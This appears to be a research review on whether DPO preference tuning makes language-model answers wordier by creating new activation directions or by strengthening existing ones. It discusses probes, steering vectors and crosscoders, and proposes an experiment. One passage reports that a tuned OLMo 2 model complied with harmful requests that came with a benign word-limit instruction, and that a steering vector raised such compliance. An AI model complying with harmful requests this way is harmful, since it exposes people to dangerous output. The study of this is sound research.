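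*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identified three attention heads in layer 18 of a language model that appear to count down to a requested sentence length. All three attend to the part of the prompt that specifies the length. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third at the end. This looks like planning, but only for the end of a sentence whose length the user chose. To connect such heads with preference tuning, researchers would have to find ones that affect stopping when the prompt doesn't mention length, then compare their activity before and after tuning.

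## Does preference tuning create verbosity features or strengthen ones from pretraining?

Preference tuning probably makes answers longer mainly by changing how a model uses features it already has. A conciseness vector from a tuned model also shortens a base model's text, and an SFT model's activations already distinguish its own short replies from the wordier ones that preference tuning produces. But most studies compare base models with fully tuned ones, which mixes the effects of SFT and preference tuning, and few measure length.

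### Three hypotheses

Suppose that moving a preference-tuned model's activations along a direction $u$ makes its answers longer. The direction could be new, meaning that tuning changed the later layers to respond to it. Tuning could also have strengthened a direction from pretraining, either by raising the average projection onto it or by making the same projection affect length more. Or tuning could have left the direction and its effect unchanged but changed which prompts activate it, so that a greeting now activates it as strongly as a request for an essay did before.

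In a toy model, length depends on the projection in a straight line:

$$\text{length} = b + k\,(u \cdot h)$$

Say that the SFT model averages 200 tokens and the DPO model 300. All of these changes would explain the difference:

| Hypothesis | Effect $k$ of one unit | Projection $u \cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | 0 → 50 tokens | 2 → 2 |
| Old direction, higher activation | 50 → 50 tokens | 2 → 4 |
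| Old direction, larger effect | 50 → 100 tokens | 2 → 2 |
| Old direction, new triggers | 50 → 50 tokens | 2 → 6 on half the prompts, 2 → 2 on the rest |

Steering both models by the same amount measures $k$, and running both on the same texts measures the change in projection. The texts have to be the same because the DPO model's own answers are longer, so any direction that tracks the number of tokens written so far would have a higher average projection on those answers even if tuning had not changed it.

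The hypotheses are also compatible, and each can apply to SFT as well as preference tuning. If SFT created a direction and DPO strengthened it, the direction would look new in any comparison between a base model and a finished chat model.

### Length is harder to predict in base models

Dong and colleagues trained separate length probes on four base models and their tuned versions. The probes' predictions correlated with the true lengths in both, but more weakly in the base models. They found the same gap for the number of steps in a maths solution. For other properties, such as which animal a story would feature or which multiple-choice option the model would choose, the probes clearly beat chance on both kinds of model. They conclude that models learn to plan content during pretraining, whereas structural properties such as length need further reinforcement from fine-tuning.

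The results for content are a useful control because they show that base models' activations aren't hard to read in general. But each probe predicted the length of its own model's answers, and base models don't end answers consistently. They may stop after a sentence or continue into another question. The length of their answers may therefore be harder to predict from the prompt, even if their activations represent length well.

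A fairer test would run the base model on a prompt and use its activations to predict the length of the tuned model's answer. If these predictions were as accurate as those made from the tuned model's activations, the base model would already contain the relevant information, and tuning would mostly have connected it to when the model stops.

Separate probes also can't show whether the two models use the same direction. Testing that would require applying the tuned model's probe to the base model without retraining it. The tuned models are finished chat or instruction models, so the gap could also come entirely from SFT, which teaches a model where answers usually end.

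### A brevity vector works in a base model

Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from the tuned versions of two Gemma 2 models and added them to the base versions. Most of these tests used format instructions, and the vectors made the base models follow the formats more often. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than vectors from the base model itself.

The conciseness vector from the tuned 9-billion-parameter model also shortened the base version's output, and more so at higher strengths. The length test did not include a conciseness vector from the base model for comparison, so the finding that a tuned model's vectors can work better than the base model's applies only to format.

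This is fairly direct evidence that tuning did not create a completely new direction, because the base model's untuned later layers responded to the vector as expected. In the toy model, $k$ was nonzero before tuning.

However, the vector represents a request for brevity, which may work differently from whatever sets a model's usual answer length. A base model has no default length for an assistant's answers, so tuning might still have to create a direction for that default. The test also lacked a comparison with random vectors.

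### Adding vectors turns a base model into an assistant

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a broader test. The author froze Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, and used gradient descent to train vectors to add at every layer. The vectors contained at most 276,000 numbers in total and were trained on 100 to 20,000 conversations from a public SFT dataset.

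Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the model on 25 short tasks. With the best vectors, the base model came close to the official tuned version. Its main weakness was ending its turns properly, although it did so much more often than without the vectors. With the vectors reversed, the model still wrote conversations but produced the end token far less often. When the vectors were applied at more than about four times their normal strength, the model stopped immediately.

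So adding fixed vectors to a base model can make it stop earlier or later without any change to its weights. Part of this result is trivial, because the author added vectors at every layer, including the last, where any model has a direction for stopping. Repeating the test with vectors only in the first half of the network would show whether the base model's own layers pass the signal on.

The result also concerns SFT, since the vectors were trained on example answers rather than preferences. The author did not measure answer length. The result does not show that SFT itself works by adding vectors. The activations of the base and tuned models differed by much more than the size of the trained vectors, which the author takes as a sign that SFT and the vectors work through very different mechanisms.

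### Is preference tuning the same as adding a vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO works almost exactly like adding a fixed vector to a model's activations. If preference tuning did only this, the question would be much easier to answer, because researchers could subtract the vector and see whether answers returned to their previous length.

Their argument starts from a single choice between two tokens. Let $h$ be the network's final vector and $e_y$ the stored vector for token $y$. The log-probability of $y$ is $e_y \cdot h$ minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. When two tokens $y^+$ and $y^-$ compete to follow the same text, that term cancels:

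$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}) \cdot h = v \cdot h$$

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $h$ therefore points along $v$ for every prompt, and only its size varies. If the preferred answer continues with "However" where the rejected answer ends, $v$ is the vector for "However" minus the vector for the end token. If $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 4$, moving $h$ by $0.2v$ raises the log-odds of "However" over stopping by 0.8. In the earlier example with 20-token sentences, lowering the log-odds of stopping by about that much at every sentence end doubled the length of the answer.

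In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove the more modest result that one step of gradient descent on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to steering, with the learning rate as the steering strength. The proof assumes the step changes the activations directly, whereas real training changes the weights, and the same change in weights moves different activations in different ways. They also caution that full fine-tuning adds up many small steps on several behaviours, while steering takes one large step in one direction.

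### Why the argument fails for whole answers

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, explain where the single-vector argument stops working. The formula is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model is reading two different texts, so there are two different vectors $h$ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. For one token $y$ at one position, the gradient of its log-probability is

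$$\nabla_h \log \pi(y) = e_y - \sum_z \pi(z)\, e_z$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This depends on which token comes next and on the probabilities the model currently gives to all the others, so it changes from one position to the next.

Even at the first token where two answers differ, $v$ depends on which two tokens they are. The tokens might be "However" and the end token in one pair of answers, and "Sure" and "I" in another. Jafari and colleagues note that nothing in the formula gives these pairs a common direction. The average of $v$ across pairs could be close to zero.

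Length is a partial exception, because every complete answer contains the end token. In the earlier toy model, the stopping probability $s$ is the same at every sentence end. If the preferred answer has $n_w$ sentences and the rejected one has $n_l$, the terms for the end token's vector add up to $-s\,(n_w - n_l)$. Every pair with a longer preferred answer then pushes the final vector away from the end token, whatever the answers are about. DPO could make answers longer through this shared component alone, without changing how earlier layers represent length.

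Jafari and colleagues also tested how well a fixed vector describes the effects of preference training. For 150 concepts, they used the DPO loss to train small adapters for the attention layers of six models, then compared the average shift the adapters caused with an ordinary difference-in-means vector. The two matched more closely for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how a discussion develops.

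If verbosity follows this pattern, tuning might add formatting roughly as a fixed vector would, but elaboration would depend more on the prompt. This is a guess from related concepts. Low agreement also shows only that the shift differs from that particular vector. In addition, the adapters learned from prompts that described the desired concept, which ordinary preference tuning doesn't use.

### How strong is the evidence for a single vector?

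Even if the derivation fails in general, its conclusion could still be roughly true of real models. Raina and colleagues tested the conclusion by applying DPO to Llama-2-7B and comparing the final activations on the same prompts before and after. The shift on each prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. When they subtracted the average shift from the tuned model's activations, its scores fell almost to their level before DPO.

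A cosine this high leaves more room for differences between prompts than it seems to. Suppose that every prompt's shift has a shared part of size 10 and a perpendicular part of size 3 that is different for each prompt. The cosine with the average is then about

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

although the part specific to each prompt is almost a third as large as the shared one. Whatever makes the answers to some prompts longer could be in that part. They also report that one direction accounts for nearly all of the shifts taken together, but this would be true in the example as well if the specific parts were spread over many directions.

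The subtraction has a different problem, which is that the scores used to judge it should also fall if it merely damages the text. These scores measured alignment, preference prediction and similarity to the DPO model's output, and there was no comparison with subtracting a random vector of the same size. Answer length would have been a more specific test, because damaged text has no particular reason to return to its length before DPO.

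The DPO training started from a pretrained model, with no SFT in between, so much of the shared shift could come from learning to behave like an assistant, which SFT would normally have taught already. The shift from an SFT model to a DPO model might be smaller and more varied.

### What DPO does to toxicity

Toxicity is a useful comparison because researchers have traced how DPO reduces it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO leaves the parts of a model that produce toxic text in place. It learns an offset that moves activations out of the regions that trigger those parts, and this offset is easy to reverse. In terms of the three hypotheses, the old features and their effects remain, but fewer texts activate them.

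In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the MLP layers. Some of these shifts reduced toxicity, and others promoted its opposite.

A similar pattern for length would be easy to miss. If 1,000 neurons each raised the projection onto a length direction by 0.005, the projection would rise by 5, even though no single neuron had changed much. So it would make sense to measure the change along the direction before looking for individual length neurons.

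Toxicity and length are otherwise only loosely comparable. Toxicity often depends on a few words that the model should avoid, while length results from hundreds of separate decisions to continue. Tuning also reduces toxicity but increases length, and increasing a behavior might require different changes to the model than reducing one.

### Wordier greetings in OLMo 2

The study closest to the question compares an SFT model directly with the DPO model trained from it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to find out which training pairs cause which changes in behaviour. They had both models answer the same prompts, then ran both answers through the SFT model and took the difference in average activations:

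$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{h}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{DPO model's answer}) - \bar{h}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{SFT model's answer})$$

For each training pair, they computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers. A high cosine similarity between the two differences suggests that the pair helped cause the change.

They then grouped a random sample of prompts and training pairs by these similarities, without deciding in advance what to look for. In one group, the DPO model gave wordier replies to short greetings such as "Hi". In another, it had learned to put section titles in bold.

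All the activations come from the SFT model, so that model must already represent some difference between the short replies and the wordier ones. This difference resembles the one between preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. DPO therefore didn't need to create a representation of it. But the replies differ in content as well as length, so the difference may reflect friendliness or an offer of help.

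The results also weakly suggest new triggers for verbosity, because this group contained only greetings, whereas a uniform increase in verbosity should affect all kinds of prompts. But greetings resemble each other, so they might form a group even if every other answer had grown too. Comparing the lengths of the two models' answers for each type of prompt would help settle this.

Xiao and Aranguri studied a more dangerous change, in which the DPO model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Adding the vector for this behaviour to layer 20 of the SFT model raised its compliance with such requests from 0% to 29%, so the model already responded to the vector before DPO. They then removed the 30,000 training pairs most similar to the vector, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO. Harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, but only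 to 6.7% when they removed 30,000 random pairs instead.

They did not repeat these two tests for the wordier greetings. If the corresponding vector made the SFT model's replies longer, and retraining without the linked pairs kept replies short, that would be good evidence that DPO lengthened greetings through a direction that existed before DPO.

### What a crosscoder could add

The methods so far depend on choosing a direction or a behaviour to study. A crosscoder can compare two models without that choice. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations for the same texts. Leaving out constants, it rebuilds the activations of models $A$ and $B$ as

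$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Each feature has a single activation $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ in the SFT model and $d_i^B$ in the DPO model. A new length feature would have a $d_i^A$ close to zero, while a strengthened one would have similar directions in both models, with $d_i^B$ longer.

It would be harder to recognise when an old feature has gained new triggers. If a greeting activates an old length direction only in the DPO model, a single crosscoder feature can't describe this, because it has the same $f_i$ for both models. The crosscoder would probably learn an extra feature for greetings, with $d_i^A$ close to zero, which would make the feature look new. Researchers could catch this mistake by checking whether the extra feature's direction in the DPO model is nearly parallel to an older feature's direction.

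A crosscoder can also make a weak feature look absent from a model, because its training penalises long decoder vectors and may shrink that model's vector for the feature to zero. A verbosity feature that DPO greatly strengthened might then look like one that DPO created. Before calling such a feature new, researchers should check whether steering the pre-DPO model along its direction makes answers longer.

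As with probes, the choice of models to compare matters. A crosscoder trained on a base model and a chat model can find features that post-training changed, but it can't show whether SFT or preference tuning changed them.

Ferrao and colleagues used an ordinary sparse autoencoder to find some evidence that preference tuning strengthens existing features. They lowered a preference loss just by turning such features up or down, mostly ones related to style. Existing features can therefore be enough to fit preferences, but this doesn't show that ordinary tuning relies on them, because their adapter couldn't create new ones.

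### The experiment that would settle it

The best test would follow one length direction through the base, SFT and DPO versions of the same model. OLMo 2 is a natural choice because its developers released all three, along with the training data. However, they used length-normalized DPO, so the model's answers may not have become much longer. If they didn't, researchers could run ordinary DPO on the same data, starting from the same SFT model.

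The experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Sample many answers to each of a set of neutral prompts from the SFT model. Build a length direction $u$ from the difference between long and short complete answers to the same prompt.
2. Apply a probe trained on the SFT model to the other two models without changing it, and also train a new probe on each. If only the new probes work, length information is present but its direction has changed.
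3. Have all three models read identical texts, and compare their projections onto $u$ separately for greetings, factual questions, essays and so on.
4. Push each model by the same amount along $u$, and along random directions for comparison, to measure how strongly $u$ affects length.
5. Subtract the average shift between the SFT and DPO models from the DPO model's activations, and see whether the old length returns.

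The base model was never trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Those tokens alone could make its activations differ from the tuned model's, so the texts should also be available in a plain format without them.

For the last step, the shift at layer $\ell$ is

$$\delta_\ell = \overline{h_\ell^{\text{DPO}} - h_\ell^{\text{SFT}}}$$

averaged over identical texts. Researchers should subtract it at one layer at a time. The residual stream carries a change at layer 10 forward to layer 11, so subtracting the full shift at both would remove much of it twice. If $T$ is the average answer length, the share of the growth that a subtraction undoes is

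$$R = \frac{T_{\text{DPO}} - T_{\text{edited}}}{T_{\text{DPO}} - T_{\text{SFT}}}$$

If the SFT model averages 200 tokens, the DPO model 300 and the edited model 230, the edit removes 70 of the 100 added tokens, so $R$ is 70%. Subtracting only the shift's component along the length direction $u$, which is $(u \cdot \delta_\ell)\,u$, would show how much of this reduction depends on that direction. If subtracting the full shift restored the SFT model's length but subtracting only this component had no effect, DPO would be lengthening answers through other parts of the shift.

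Lengths should be compared separately for each type of prompt, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose that DPO raised the projection by 2 on greetings and by 0 on maths problems, that both are equally common, and that each unit adds 50 tokens. Replies to greetings then get 100 tokens longer and maths answers stay the same. Subtracting the average shift of 1 everywhere leaves replies to greetings 50 tokens longer than before DPO and maths answers 50 tokens shorter. The average length returns exactly to its old value, so $R$ is 100%.

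Researchers have already done several parts of this experiment, but on different models and mostly for other behaviours:

| Part of the experiment | Closest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing length at different stages | Dong and colleagues trained separate probes on base and tuned models | The same probe at every stage, including SFT |
| Steering an earlier model with a later model's vector | Stolfo and colleagues shortened a base model's text | A vector for length when nobody asks for brevity |
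| Comparing SFT and DPO activations on identical texts | Xiao and Aranguri found cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 on harmful answers | Projections onto a length direction |
| Subtracting the average shift | Raina and colleagues reversed most of DPO's effect on their scores | An SFT model as the starting point, and a measurement of length |
| Retraining without the responsible pairs | Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful compliance | The same for wordier replies |

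Most of the missing evidence can be gathered from two or three existing models without new training, unless OLMo 2's answers turn out not to have grown longer during preference tuning. Retraining takes more computing, but finding the preference pairs to remove adds little. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs in OLMo 2's preference data in about 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU.
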